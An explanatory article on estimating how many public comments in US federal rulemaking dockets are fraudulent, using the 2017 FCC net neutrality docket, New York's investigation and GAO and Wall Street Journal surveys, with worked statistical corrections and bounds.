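# Estimating how many comments in a large public docket are fraudulent

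## Public dockets and what counts as a fraudulent comment

Before a federal agency in the United States issues a regulation, it usually has to publish a proposal and invite public comments. The agency keeps the comments and its own documents in a docket, the official file of the rulemaking. A docket can hold anywhere from a handful of comments to millions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported more than 4 million on a 2014 proposal to limit greenhouse gas emissions from power plants. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million in 2017 on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that made internet providers treat all traffic alike. Millions of those comments were fraudulent, meaning that they carried the names of people who had not written them or who did not exist. The prevalence of fraud in a docket is the share of its comments that are fraudulent.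 Investigators and researchers have to estimate it because agencies do not check who their commenters are.

### How comments reach a docket

The procedure comes from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. An agency publishes its proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, and accepts "written data, views, or arguments" from anyone interested. It then issues a final rule with a statement of the rule's basis and purpose, ordinarily at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Courts expect the agency to answer comments that raise significant points, but not every comment individually. An agency can skip the advance notice when it finds "good cause", such as an emergency, but it usually still accepts comments. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed 116 major rules that agencies had issued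 without a prior proposal and found that agencies had asked for comments on 99 percent of them.

Most agencies collect comments through Regulations.gov, a shared government website, but the FCC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) run their own systems. An earlier audit, GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2019), found considerable differences in how ten agencies that receive many comments collect them. On Regulations.gov, each agency chose which fields to show on its form. In December 2018, EPA's form had no field for a name or an address, while the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau required a first name, a last name and an organisation, and the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division required a name and most of a postal address. None of the eight agencies GAO examined on the site required an email address, and all eight also accepted comments on paper.

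The FCC's Electronic Comment Filing System required a name, a postal address and a docket number, and left email optional. A commenter could type a short "Express" comment or file a longer "Standard" one. Organisations could submit comments in quantity through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send data directly to the system. In only two proceedings, the net neutrality rulemakings of 2015 and 2017, the FCC also accepted bulk uploads of spreadsheets containing names, addresses and comments.

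The APA does not require commenters to identify themselves or agencies to verify the identities that commenters give. GAO found that all ten agencies accepted anonymous comments in practice, whatever their forms required. A commenter could submit a comment by entering "Anonymous Anonymous", putting a single letter in each box or making up an address. The websites also kept little information that could later expose a false name. Regulations.gov never linked a visitor's internet address to a particular comment, and the FCC would have had to match the times in its server logs against the times on its comments to make that link.

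When people told the FCC in 2017 that someone had used their names, staff directed them to file the complaint as a new comment and left the original in place. Each complaint therefore added a comment to the docket, and the fake one still counted. In 2019, GAO recommended that agencies explain how they post comments, because readers could otherwise draw wrong conclusions about who had commented and how many people had. Its recommendations did not address verification.

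The checks introduced since then test whether a commenter is human, not who the commenter is, so a person who types a stolen name into the form by hand would pass. The General Services Administration, which now runs Regulations.gov, added tools that help agencies verify that a commenter is human. *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements in agency procedure, distinguishes these tools from technology that requires commenters to prove their identity. The *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Higgins of Louisiana, would have agencies verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human submitted each electronic comment.

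### Which comments are fraudulent

People use "fake" for several kinds of comments that an estimate has to distinguish. A comment is fraudulent if it uses a real person's identity without their consent (an impersonated comment) or carries the name of an author who does not exist (a fictitious-identity comment).

A form letter is not a fraudulent comment. An organisation writes the text in advance, and real people agree to send it under their own names. In a Federal Highway Administration rulemaking on transportation performance standards, 5,858 of about 8,000 comments were identical, and the League of American Bicyclists had evidently drafted the text for its members. ACUS said that widespread participation of this kind is not a problem in itself. During the debate over its recommendation, the advocacy group Free Press objected to any approach that would equate comments from the public at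 large with fraudulent ones.

Anonymous comments are not fraudulent, because they don't claim anyone else's name. They are lawful and common. Of the 52 agency offices that GAO questioned in 2018, 39 had received some. A person who files the same comment forty times under her own name inflates the total, but each comment is correctly attributed. If she used forty invented names, all forty comments would be fraudulent.

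AI-written comments cause the most confusion. ACUS defines computer-generated comments as those whose substance comes from software rather than from humans, and Higgins's bill has a similar definition that mentions artificial intelligence. Neither definition depends on whose name is on the comment. Someone who asks a language model to draft a comment, reads it, and submits it under her own name has not committed fraud. The GAO report that the bill requests on the prevalence of computer-generated comments would therefore not measure the prevalence of fraud. Steven Balla of George Washington University, quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Spamming democracy* (2023), described the real worry as a mass of computer-generated material that is also "falsely attributed".

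Whether a comment is fraudulent depends on whether the person named consented, which can be hard to establish. In 2019 the chair of the SEC praised letters from "Main Street investors" who supported a rule he was proposing. Reporters then found that an industry-funded group, the 60 Plus Association, had organised and written them. A retired teacher had signed a letter she did not write, and a public servant had let a public affairs firm use her name after reading the letter. Those two letters are misleading but not fraudulent, because the people named agreed. A retired couple could not recall writing a letter, and theirs cannot be classified without finding out what they had been asked.

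Joke names are also hard to classify. One of the identical bicycling comments came from "Elvis Presley", which may have been a pseudonym or the sender's real name, and the name alone isn't enough to determine which. GAO's category of "false identity information" includes "John Doe", "Mickey Mouse" and stolen identities. It seems better to treat "John Doe" as anonymous and to report obvious jokes separately, since they deceive nobody.

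Scholars do not agree on the label. The law professor Michael Herz, who discusses the Presley comment and the SEC letters in *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, avoids "fraudulent" because it states a legal conclusion that he thinks is wrong. He prefers "malattributed". ACUS speaks of "falsely attributed" comments, meaning comments attributed to people who did not submit them. The choice has numerical consequences, since a literal reader of the ACUS wording might leave out invented people altogether. Take an invented docket of 1,000 comments:

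| Kind of comment | Number | Fraudulent? |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonated | 150 | Yes |
| Fictitious identity | 250 | Yes |
| Form letter, sender's own name | 350 | No |
| Anonymous | 50 | No |
| Repeated by one person under her own name | 40 | No |
| AI-written, with the named person's consent | 60 | No |
| Individually written, sender's own name | 100 | No |

The prevalence is 400 in 1,000, or 40 percent. Other definitions give different figures without any counting error. An analyst who counts only misused real identities gets 15 percent, one who adds the anonymous comments to the fraudulent ones gets 45 percent, and a journalist who calls everything copied, repeated or machine-written fake can report 85 percent.

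### What the prevalence is a share of

Even with the definition fixed, the denominator can change the answer. The natural denominator is all comments in the docket, but agencies count comments differently. A letter signed by 10,000 people counts as 10,000 submissions under EPA's guidance and as one under the Labor Department's. If a docket holds that letter, with genuine signatures, plus 5,000 fraudulent comments and 5,000 ordinary ones, the prevalence is 25 percent by EPA's count and about 50 percent by the Labor Department's. GAO found that the totals on Regulations.gov were sometimes wrong and left them out of its report. ACUS has since recommended that any total an agency reports include identical comments, even if the agency posts only one copy.

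A second possible denominator is the set of comments with an email address. An email survey can cover only these comments, a limit that GAO accepted when it later surveyed commenters. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 comments in the invented docket have an address, including 350 of the 400 fraudulent ones. The prevalence within that group is 50 percent, ten percentage points higher than in the whole docket, and researchers could not detect this difference from the survey alone.

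Political arguments usually need a third denominator, the comments on one side. If 500 of the 1,000 comments favour the rule and 300 of those are fraudulent, while 100 of the 500 opposing comments are fraudulent, the prevalence is 60 percent among supporting comments and 20 percent among opposing ones. The docket appears evenly split, but without the fraudulent comments it has 200 in favour and 400 against.

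### Why the flagged share is not the prevalence

Analysts can rarely establish directly whether each comment in a large docket is fraudulent, so they look for flags, which are signs that a comment is suspect, such as copied text or a dead email address. The share of flagged comments is easy to compute, and it often appears in headlines as the share that is fake. But flags miss some fraudulent comments and mark some honest ones.

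Two numbers describe these errors. Sensitivity (Se) is the proportion of fraudulent comments that the flag marks. Specificity (Sp) is the proportion of non-fraudulent comments that it leaves unmarked. If p is the prevalence, the flagged share f has two parts, the fraudulent comments the flag caught and the honest ones it caught by mistake:

f = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives the correction:

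p = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, when they measure how common a disease is with an imperfect test.

Suppose a flag with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7 marks 50 percent of a 1,000-comment docket. The estimated fraudulent share is p = (0.5 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.2 / 0.5, or 40 percent. The flag marks 320 of the 400 fraudulent comments and 180 of the 600 others, so 36 percent of the 500 comments it marks are not fraudulent.

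The correction is only as accurate as the two error rates, and changes in them can shift the estimate a lot. With the same 50 percent flagged and sensitivity of 0.8, the estimated prevalence falls to 25 percent if specificity is 0.6 and rises to 57 percent if it is 0.9. When sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, honest and fraudulent comments are flagged at the same rate, so the denominator is zero and no estimate is possible. A negative result usually means that the assumed specificity is too low for the docket.

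An analyst can measure the error rates only on comments whose status is known by some other means, preferably from the same docket, because a flag's specificity can differ greatly between dockets. A copied-text flag would have marked about 73 percent of the bicycling comments. If the League's members all sent their letters willingly, that docket contained almost no fraud, and the flag's specificity was roughly 0.27. In a docket without a letter campaign, the same flag might rarely mark an honest comment. Letter campaigns also tend to be stronger on one side than the other, so using a single specificity for the whole docket can make the side with more form letters look more fraudulent than it is.

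### Whether the prevalence matters

Agencies have long maintained that the number of comments, fake or real, should not decide anything. "The comment process is not a vote," EPA tells the public, and Regulations.gov has given the same advice. Herz makes the fullest argument for this view. A false vote does damage because it counts as much as a true one, but a rule has to rest on law, facts and reasoning, so a comment matters only for its content. Fraudulent comments mostly repeat a bottom-line preference and contain very little information, and an unknown name adds no weight to a copied text. Herz repeats law professor Cynthia Farina's comparison of fake comments to pink eye, which looks dreadful but is not that serious. He adds that even a docket free of fakes would be a poor measure of opinion, since the people who comment are not a representative sample.

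Herz also doubts that filing fake comments is generally a crime. The federal mail and wire fraud statutes protect money and property. In *Cleveland v. United States*, the Supreme Court held unanimously that an unissued video poker licence was not property in Louisiana's hands, so false statements in a licence application did not defraud the state of property. The law against false statements to the government covers only material ones. A random name on a duplicate letter would not be material, though a false claim to be a research chemist would. He also notes that several petitions challenging the FCC's repeal in court first asserted a conflict with the APA's notice-and-comment requirements, but the challengers' later briefs did not argue that point.

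Officials on the other side focus on the people whose names were used. Josh Shapiro, then Pennsylvania's attorney general, called the 2017 comments a "massive identity theft". Jessica Rosenworcel, an FCC commissioner who dissented from the repeal, said that using those identities was a crime under federal and state law and that fraud was shutting the public out of decisions. The staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Abuses of the Federal Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Process* (2019). According to Herz, its main message was that agencies must be far more vigilant in keeping their dockets to real comments from real people. Senator Rob Portman, the subcommittee's chairman, complained that agencies "are doing little to protect" the victims. ACUS takes a middle position, that false attribution can harm the people named, may deceive an agency and could lead to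 prosecution.

Herz is persuasive on what the law asks of agencies but less so on what they do. He admits that, to his knowledge, no one has tested whether fake comments influence decisions, and he thinks political appointees may care about the tally even where career staff do not. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2020) provides some evidence on the staff. Of 52 agency offices, 49 said that comments had led to substantive changes in at least some final rules, and one agency explained that the number of comments on an issue can help it spot drafting or compliance problems. Herz also wrote before New York's attorney general settled in 2021 with marketing firms behind some of the FCC comments. The settlements were civil, so they don't contradict his reading of the federal criminal statutes, but they weaken his inference that law enforcers did not think the conduct worth pursuing.

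A writer for the Center for Progressive Reform has argued that agencies should take the public views and preferences in mass comments more seriously. To do that, an agency would need to know how much of the sentiment in a docket is invented.

Volume is a separate difficulty. Software can group a million copies of one letter, whoever signed them, but a million differently worded comments can make it hard to find the few that contain something new. In July 2026 GAO reported that AI-generated comments were making it harder for the Internal Revenue Service to identify duplicates, and that the agency had no policy for mass comments or for comments written with AI.

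These concerns call for different figures. The harm to people whose identities were taken depends on the number of impersonated comments, regardless of the docket's size. The distortion of apparent public opinion depends on the share of each side's comments that are fraudulent, including those filed under invented names.

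## Counting from investigators' records: the 2017 FCC docket

Investigators with legal powers can count fraudulent comments in batches. They identify who filed a batch, obtain the filer's records and check whether the people named ever agreed to comment. If nobody did, every comment in the batch is fraudulent. The New York attorney general's office used this method on the FCC's 2017 net neutrality docket. In May 2021, after about four years, it announced that nearly 18 million of the docket's more than 22 million comments were fake, or roughly four in five. This count is the best available check on the results of researchers without such powers, who have to rely on flags and surveys.

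### How the docket filled up

In mid-January 2017, a few days before Donald Trump took office, a small group of senior broadband executives circulated a plan for overturning the 2015 net neutrality rules. Shepardson (2021) reported for Reuters that the plan included a campaign to show public support for the repeal they expected. The executives ran the campaign through Broadband for America, an industry-funded nonprofit. They wrote in internal documents that the comments would give Ajit Pai, the FCC's Republican chairman, "volume and intellectual cover".

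The FCC announced its proposal in April. On 7 May the comedian John Oliver asked his television audience to comment in defence of the rules, and the FCC's website went down. The agency's chief information officer blamed a cyberattack, but its inspector general later concluded that the system probably could not handle the number of visitors, according to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments on FCC's Net Neutrality Rollback* (2021).

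Three days after the broadcast, reporters found identical messages against the rules arriving in bulk. Some of the people named told the reporters they had sent nothing, and more than two dozen signed an open letter to Pai. In July a conservative watchdog group announced that it had also found 1.3 million probable fakes in favour of net neutrality, according to Fortune (2017). These gave addresses in France, Russia and Germany, and almost all came from two email domains. When the comment period closed at the end of August, the docket had more than five times as many comments as the previous net neutrality proceeding. The FCC voted three to two for repeal on 14 December 2017.

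### What the investigators could see

Eric Schneiderman, then New York's attorney general, opened his investigation in the spring of 2017. His office had the public docket but wanted the FCC's server logs to find out who had sent the comments. In an open letter reprinted in the Madison County Courier (*Schneiderman*, 2017), he told Pai that he had asked at least nine times in five months without a substantive answer. The FCC's inspector general offered to help on 4 December, but the agency's general counsel still refused that month, arguing that a state had no authority to investigate a federal rulemaking and that releasing the logs would expose legitimate commenters' internet addresses. The office eventually got the logs, probably from the inspector general, according to Gizmodo Australia.

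The logs recorded each time an organisation sent a comment through the FCC's programming interface, and the internet address it came from. They did not contain the comments or the commenters' names, so investigators had to match the log entries to the docket by time. For comments that arrived as bulk spreadsheets, the upload records often showed who had sent them.

The office needed the senders' files to establish whether the people named had consented. In October 2018 it subpoenaed 14 organisations. Most had opposed net neutrality, but they also included three of its main defenders, Free Press, Demand Progress and Fight for the Future. By then, investigators had sorted the suspect comments into four groups, each apparently linked to its own network of advocacy organisations, trade associations and consultants.

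Internal emails and planning documents showed why the industry wanted comments, but the evidence that the comments were fake came mainly from the records of lead generators. These marketing firms collect people's contact details for a fee, and in this case they were also supposed to collect people's consent. Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on the campaign, and its lobbying firm hired the lead generators. Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* reports that nearly 80 percent of the industry's comments came through "co-registration", in which a website offers a reward, such as a discounted children's film, in return for a visitor's name and address. The campaign's appeal was meant to run beside the offer so that visitors could choose to join.

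The investigators found that Fluent, the largest of these firms, supplied about 4.8 million comments and never asked anyone for consent. It reused the details of people who had registered for something else. When consumers complained, it fabricated the web pages on which they had supposedly agreed, according to ITPro's *Most comments in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake*.

Another firm, LCX, reported that its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to join. Investigators compared its list with other data and found that it had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from stolen records posted online in 2016. LCX had taken most of the remaining 100,000 or so from a list it had supplied for a different FCC proceeding a year earlier.

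*The New Way To Hack Democracy* (2019) provides a partial check on the LCX finding. BuzzFeed News had already examined the same batch for that article, using the FCC's upload files and the stolen data. It found that 94 percent of the email addresses came from one data breach and that almost all the others matched names from the earlier proceeding. Ninety-four percent of 1.5 million comments is 1.41 million, almost exactly the state's figure. The two results rest on different records, but they may not be fully independent because the state's investigators could have read the article before they finished.

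### The breakdown

The count has three parts. The shares below use 22 million as the total and are approximate, because the office gave most of its figures as "more than" a round number.

| Group | Comments | Share of docket | Identities used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry campaign, for repeal | 8.5 million | 39% | Real people |
| One student, against repeal | 7.7 million | 35% | Invented |
| Unknown source, against repeal | 1.6 million | 7% | Invented |
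| All other comments | 4.2 million | 19% | Not counted as fake |

The student, a 19-year-old in California, filed the comments with automated software. They are almost certainly the nearly eight million comments that Pai mentioned in a December 2018 statement reported by Fleishman (2018) in *FCC Chair Ajit Pai Admits Millions of Russian and Fake Comments*. Those comments had email addresses from domains linked to FakeMailGenerator.com, a disposable email service. Each consisted of the same single sentence in favour of the rules, and many combined a plausible name with a street and city that do not go together.

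The office did not find out who sent the other 1.6 million. Arbel (2021) reported in *New York Attorney General*, an Associated Press article, that many of them had mailing addresses outside the United States. The comments that the watchdog group flagged in July 2017 may be among the 1.6 million, since they took the same side and also had foreign addresses, but nobody seems to have confirmed a link.

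Press accounts often fail to distinguish these parts. Gizmodo's *Telecoms Paid Henchmen to Flood FCC With Anti-Net Neutrality Comments From Stolen Identities* and ITPro both attributed all 9.3 million fictitious-identity comments to the student, and Route Fifty wrote that nearly all of the 22 million comments were fraudulent.

Fraud was about equally common on the two sides, with 9.3 million fake comments for the rules and 8.5 million against. The count is harder to dismiss as partisan because the office attributed more of the fakes to the side that Schneiderman favoured. He had publicly supported net neutrality, and Pai called his investigation a publicity stunt. The fake comments against the rules did much more harm to individuals, because the industry's lead generators used real people's names, while the student made names up.

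### The settlements

Six firms settled, three in 2021 and three in 2023. Insurance Journal (2023) gives the number of fake comments or responses that the office attributed to each firm.

| Firm | Year | Fake comments or responses | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 2021 | about 4.8 million | $3.7 million |
| Opt-Intelligence | 2021 | more than 250,000 | $550,000 |
| React2Media | 2021 | about 329,000 | $150,000 |
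| LCX | 2023 | 1.5 million | $500,000 |
| Lead ID | 2023 | 1.5 million | $30,000 |
| Ifficient | 2023 | more than 840,000 | $85,000 |

These figures add up to about 9.2 million, some 700,000 more than the campaign's total, probably because subcontracting caused some responses to be counted twice. Ifficient was an intermediary, and its 840,000 responses came from lead generators it had hired. Opt-Intelligence subcontracted its work to Fluent and to a second intermediary, which used React2Media and others. Leaving out Ifficient and Opt-Intelligence gives 8.1 million, and firms that the office did not name could account for the rest of the campaign's total.

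The units also differ, because the 2023 figures count consumers' responses, and one response could become a comment, a letter to Congress or both. BuzzFeed News found about 1.9 million comments in the batch containing LCX's names, and just over 1.5 million after removing exact duplicates. An estimate of prevalence should therefore start from the office's total of 8.5 million, not the sum of the firms' figures.

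Figures like Ifficient's change easily in retelling. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado marketing company to pay state after violating consumer privacy rights* (2023) described the 840,000 as Colorado residents, while New York described them as responses supplied to a national campaign. New York's version is more plausible because Colorado has only about six million residents.

The office did not conclude that the broadband companies or their lobbyists had broken New York law, because nothing it uncovered showed that they knew directly about the invented consent. But it found that the organisers had ignored several clear warning signs and hidden the industry's part in the campaign. Fluent said that its settlement concerned practices it had ended by late 2018.

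The same firms had also worked for other clients. The three that settled in 2021 had taken part in more than 100 other advocacy campaigns. LCX invented the responses behind roughly 900,000 comments submitted in 2017 and 2018 to the EPA and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, the federal agency for offshore energy. Other dockets that no one has investigated as thoroughly therefore probably contain similar fakes.

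### How the figure grew

The attorney general's office published several figures before its final one, and they did not all measure the same thing.

| Date | Real identities misused | Invented identities |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | hundreds of thousands | no figure |
| 4 December 2017 | up to 1 million | up to 8 million |
| 13 December 2017 | up to 2 million | no new figure |
| October 2018 | up to 9.53 million | no new figure |
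| May 2021 | more than 8.5 million | more than 9.3 million |

The early estimate of invented identities was already close to the final one. Inside Towers' *NY AG, Rosenworcel Call to Delay Net Neutrality Vote Over Fake Comments* (2017) quoted Schneiderman calling those identities "clearly false". Anyone could see the impossible addresses and the repeated sentence in the public docket.

The estimate of impersonated comments started far too low. A comment with a real person's name and correct address looks like any other letter-campaign comment, and only the person named or the firm that took the name can show otherwise. In late November 2017 the office set up a web page where people could search for their names and report misuse. Rockland Times' *A.G. Schneiderman Releases Details on Investigation Into Fake Net Neutrality Comments* (2017) reports that more than 5,000 people had done so by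 13 December. The final count was 8.5 million impersonated comments, or about 1,700 for every report. Most victims presumably never looked, and some were dead, including a Nassau County man who had died seven years before a comment appeared under his name.

By October 2018 the office had data from the FCC's systems, and Barbara Underwood, Schneiderman's successor, said "as many as 9.53 million" identities had been stolen. BuzzFeed News' *14 Groups Have Been Subpoenaed* (2018) reported this figure, but other accounts give 9.35 million or 9.6 million.

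The final figure for impersonation was about a million lower than the October figure of 9.53 million. The most plausible reason is that the October figure counted every comment that might have used a stolen identity, and that the office later ruled some out using the lead generators' records. The October figure may also have included comments from other campaigns that the office could not prove fraudulent.

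The count rose from 9.53 million to nearly 18 million because the larger number includes invented identities. Adding Schneiderman's 8 million invented names to Underwood's 9.53 million stolen ones would have given 17.5 million in October 2018, within 2 percent of the final count. Interim totals from an investigation like this are best read category by category, since impersonation is likely to be undercounted until someone obtains the senders' records.

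### The count as a benchmark

The New York count has no statistical margin of error because the office attributed whole campaigns instead of checking a random sample of comments. Any mistakes would therefore come in large blocks. If the office misjudged one supplier's batch, several hundred thousand comments would be in the wrong category. All six firms settled, so the figures were never tested at trial.

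The count may wrongly include people in a fraudulent campaign who did consent. The nonprofits in the industry's campaign ran their own comment pages, which drew few comments, but some of those were presumably real. An executive at CQ Roll Call, whose advocacy software apparently carried many of the identical comments, told Gizmodo that his company phoned people whose submissions looked doubtful. He said some did not remember commenting until they heard the text, and then supported it fully. His company's business included helping lobbyists with comment campaigns, so he had an interest in defending the comments, but it is common enough to forget a form letter.

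The records show that this error can have only a small effect. Fluent asked nobody, and LCX and Lead ID each invented about 1.5 million responses. Together the three account for about 7.8 million of the industry's 8.5 million comments. If all the other 700,000 were genuine, the prevalence would fall from 81 percent to 78 percent.

The weakest part of the count is the 1.6 million comments from an unknown source. The office knew who had sent the other two groups, but it had only the look of these comments to go on, and some could have come from real people abroad, who are free to comment on American rules. Leaving out this group would lower the estimate to 74 percent, and also leaving out the 700,000 industry comments would lower it to 70 percent.

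The opposite error, missing fraudulent comments, is probably larger. The office did not count the 4.2 million comments outside the three groups as fake, but nobody has shown that they are all genuine. Investigators had good reason to pursue campaigns of a million comments or more, but would have had little reason to subpoena someone who filed a few hundred under the neighbours' names. If a tenth of the remaining comments were fraudulent, the prevalence would be 83 percent, and if half were, it would be 90 percent. Together, these calculations suggest that four in five is a cautious estimate. The true figure could be some way above it and is unlikely to be far below it.

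The untraced comments can also make a flag look less accurate than it is when researchers test it against the count, because any fakes that the investigators missed are treated as genuine. Suppose a flag marks 420,000 of the 4.2 million. If all 4.2 million are genuine, the flag's specificity is 90 percent. If half of the marked comments are fakes that the office missed, and there are no other fakes among the 4.2 million, the specificity is about 95 percent.

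Sensitivity has the opposite bias. The traced fakes came from a few very large senders, and many are easy to recognise. A flag for copied text would catch nearly all of the student's 7.7 million identical sentences and so appear very sensitive. It would do worse on the more than one million industry comments that a text-generating program had worded differently, and worse still on comments that a fraudster wrote individually. Anyone applying the 2017 error rates to another docket should measure them separately for each campaign and treat the student's comments as the easiest case.

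## Asking the people named: contact surveys

Researchers who cannot subpoena a marketing firm can write to the people named on the comments and ask whether they sent them. If the researchers choose the comments at random, the share of people who deny sending theirs estimates the share of comments that are impersonated. GAO ran such a survey at ten agencies in 2019, and the *Wall Street Journal* surveyed commenters at several agencies in 2017.

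In GAO's survey on the FCC docket, only 24 percent of the people who answered denied submitting the comments filed under their names, while New York's investigators concluded that about four in five comments were fake. Both figures can be right, because a survey gets answers only from people who exist, have a working address and choose to reply.

### Drawing the sample and reading the answers

Researchers draw a survey sample from a list of comments called the sampling frame. The list can include only comments with contact details, usually an email address. GAO found that at eight of the ten agencies it reviewed, most comments had no email address.

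Researchers outside government have even less to draw on. ZNetwork, a left-wing website that summarised the *Journal*'s investigation, reported that only a few agencies publish email addresses, and that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had posted 200,000 of the 1.4 million comments on its payday-lending proposal, leaving many duplicates offline. According to GAO, the SEC posts one example from each set of duplicates and a count of the rest. A sample of posted comments would therefore miss most copies, and copies made up much of the fraud in the 2017 FCC docket.

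The researchers then draw comments at random. If they draw email addresses instead, they measure the share of addresses that someone misused, which can be very different from the share of comments that are fraudulent. Suppose nine people file one genuine comment each and a fraudster files eleven from one other address. Only one of the ten addresses was misused, but 11 of the 20 comments, or 55 percent, are fraudulent. This matters because many comments share addresses. Pew Research Center found that 57 percent of the 2017 FCC comments had duplicate or temporary email addresses, according to Benton Institute's *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality*.

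Each person then gets a message identifying the comment and asking whether they sent it. If n people answer and a share p of them deny the comment, the 95 percent margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p near one half, 119 answers give a margin of 9 percentage points and 385 give a margin of 5. A docket of 22 million comments needs about as many answers as a docket of 20,000 for the same margin. But the formula accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the people who answered are like those who did not, and that everyone answered correctly.

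Neither New York's web page for complaints nor a similar one in Pennsylvania, which Herz describes in *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, used a random sample. Reports from volunteers can show that fraud happened and set a minimum for its extent, but they cannot show what share of comments are fraudulent, because nobody knows how many people checked and found nothing wrong.

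### GAO's survey of ten agencies

On 20 June 2019 GAO (2019) began emailing more than 10,000 people two questions to establish whether they had submitted the comments linked to their addresses. It had drawn a random sample of comments on rulemakings that accepted comments from 2013 to 2017. Bolen (2019) reported in *Are You Real?*, for Bloomberg Government, that participation was voluntary, and GAO promised not to publish personal details from the replies. GAO planned to report to Congress in 2020 but published the results in September 2021.

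The FCC figures come from GAO's *Public Comments In Federal Rulemaking* (2021), a podcast interview with Seto Bagdoyan, the GAO director responsible for the work.

| Answer | Lowest and highest agency | FCC |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the comment | 48% and 87% | 63% |
| Did not send it | 5% and 30% | 24% |
| Did not recall | no range published in the summary | about 13% |

The margins of error were 9 percentage points or less at the 95 percent confidence level. Bagdoyan attributed the 13 percent who did not recall to the time that had passed, about two years for people who commented in 2017 and up to six for the earliest in the sample.

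People denied submitting comments to at least one other agency at a higher rate than to the FCC. That is odd, because New York's investigators found extensive fraud in the FCC's 2017 docket. The other agency's docket might have been worse, but it seems more likely that the survey missed many of the fraudulent comments sent to the FCC.

FedScoop's *Senators call for new measures to validate online comments on agency proposals* reported that between 5 and 30 percent of "repliers" to GAO's survey denied submitting the comments. The senators who had requested the study wrote, in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Portman, Carper Applaud Release of GAO Report*, that up to 30 percent of commenters who gave email addresses had denied submitting theirs. GAO also presented its figures as estimates for all commenters with email addresses, but this is accurate only if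 the people who ignored the email would have answered like those who replied.

The importance of that assumption depends on the response rate, which GAO's summary does not give. But a 9-point margin of error on the FCC's 63 percent requires at least 111 answers from a simple random sample. GAO emailed about 1,000 people per agency on average. If it emailed that many FCC commenters, a response rate as low as 11 percent would fit the published margin, though the true rate could be much higher.

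Removing dead addresses from the total makes a survey's response rate look better. GAO's *Calculating and Reporting Survey Response Rates* (2009), a guide for its staff, advises that an undeliverable message is generally not enough reason to drop someone from the total. This advice is especially relevant to comment surveys, because an address that never worked may belong to an invented commenter.

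### The *Wall Street Journal*'s surveys

The *Journal*'s reporters contacted more people but chose them less evenly. Benton Institute's *Millions of People Post Comments on Federal Regulations. Many Are Fake* reports that they sent surveys to nearly a million people, most of them named in the FCC docket, and that nearly 7,800 replied that the comments in their names were fake. The reporters found fakes at five agencies and on both sides of the arguments. These replies establish that the problem was widespread, but they came from less than 1 percent of the people contacted.

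The reporters also worked with the research firm Mercury Analytics to examine 818,000 identical FCC comments. Of about 2,700 people named on these comments, 72 percent said they had nothing to do with them. ZNetwork describes the 2,700 as the people contacted, but they were more likely the people who answered, since otherwise almost everyone contacted would have had to reply.

If so, the formula gives a margin of less than 2 points. That margin applies to people willing to answer, and the figure covers only one text, which the reporters chose because it was so common. The set was about 4 percent of the docket, and the 72 percent may not hold for the rest.

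The survey on the Labor Department's fiduciary rule was far smaller. The department was reconsidering the rule, which would have required financial advisers to act in their retirement clients' best interests. According to ThinkAdvisor, a news site for financial advisers, Mercury surveyed 345 of the commenters. Fifty answered (14 percent), and 20 of them said they had never sent a comment. A Pennsylvania salesperson whose name appeared on a comment told the *Journal* that he had not posted it and did not agree with it.

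Twenty denials in 50 answers is 40 percent. With so few answers, the exact interval is safer than the margin formula. Its lower limit is the true share at which 20 or more denials in 50 answers would happen only 2.5 percent of the time, and its upper limit is the share at which 20 or fewer would happen just as rarely. These limits are 26 and 55 percent. The margin formula gives nearly the same range here, 26 to 54 percent, but it fails when denials are rare. For one denial in 50, it gives a lower limit below zero, while the exact interval runs from about 0.1 to 11 percent.

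The 40 percent also covers only part of the fiduciary docket. James Grimaldi, one of the reporters, said in a WUNC radio interview, *'WSJ' Analysis Shows Fake Comments Submitted To Government Agencies*, that the team looked for comments that seemed to come from the general public and set aside those with credible letterheads. Accounts of the numbers are hard to reconcile. NAPA Net, a news site for retirement-plan advisers, wrote that the survey went to 345 people "among more than 3,100 comments".

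If the 345 were a sample of 3,100 comments from the general public, 40 percent would mean about 1,240 impersonated comments. If the 345 were all the comments from the general public, and the other 2,750 or so were genuine letters from firms and groups, the same rate would mean 138 impersonated comments, or less than 5 percent of the total. The 20 denials are consistent with both estimates, and only a full description of the sampling frame could show which is right.

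### What the missing answers could hide

Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. In a comment survey, it can make the estimate of fraud too high if people who find a stranger's opinions under their own name are angry enough to reply at once, as people in the *Journal*'s survey were. It can also make the estimate too low if people who never commented take an email about "your comment" for spam and delete it, while real commenters reply because they care about the issue and recognise the subject.

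An analyst who does not want to guess can calculate worst-case bounds, the lowest and highest shares possible if nothing is assumed about the people who did not answer. The lowest share treats all of them as genuine commenters, and the highest treats all of them as impersonated:

lowest = denials / people contacted

highest = (people contacted − confirmations) / people contacted

In the fiduciary survey, the lowest possible share of fraudulent comments is 20/345, or 6 percent. If the other 30 people who answered all confirmed their comments, the highest is 315/345, or 91 percent. The gap between these bounds equals the share of people who did not answer, 86 percent, so writing to more people would not close it. The *Journal* wrote to nearly a million people, and the 7,800 denials it received set a lower bound of only 0.8 percent.

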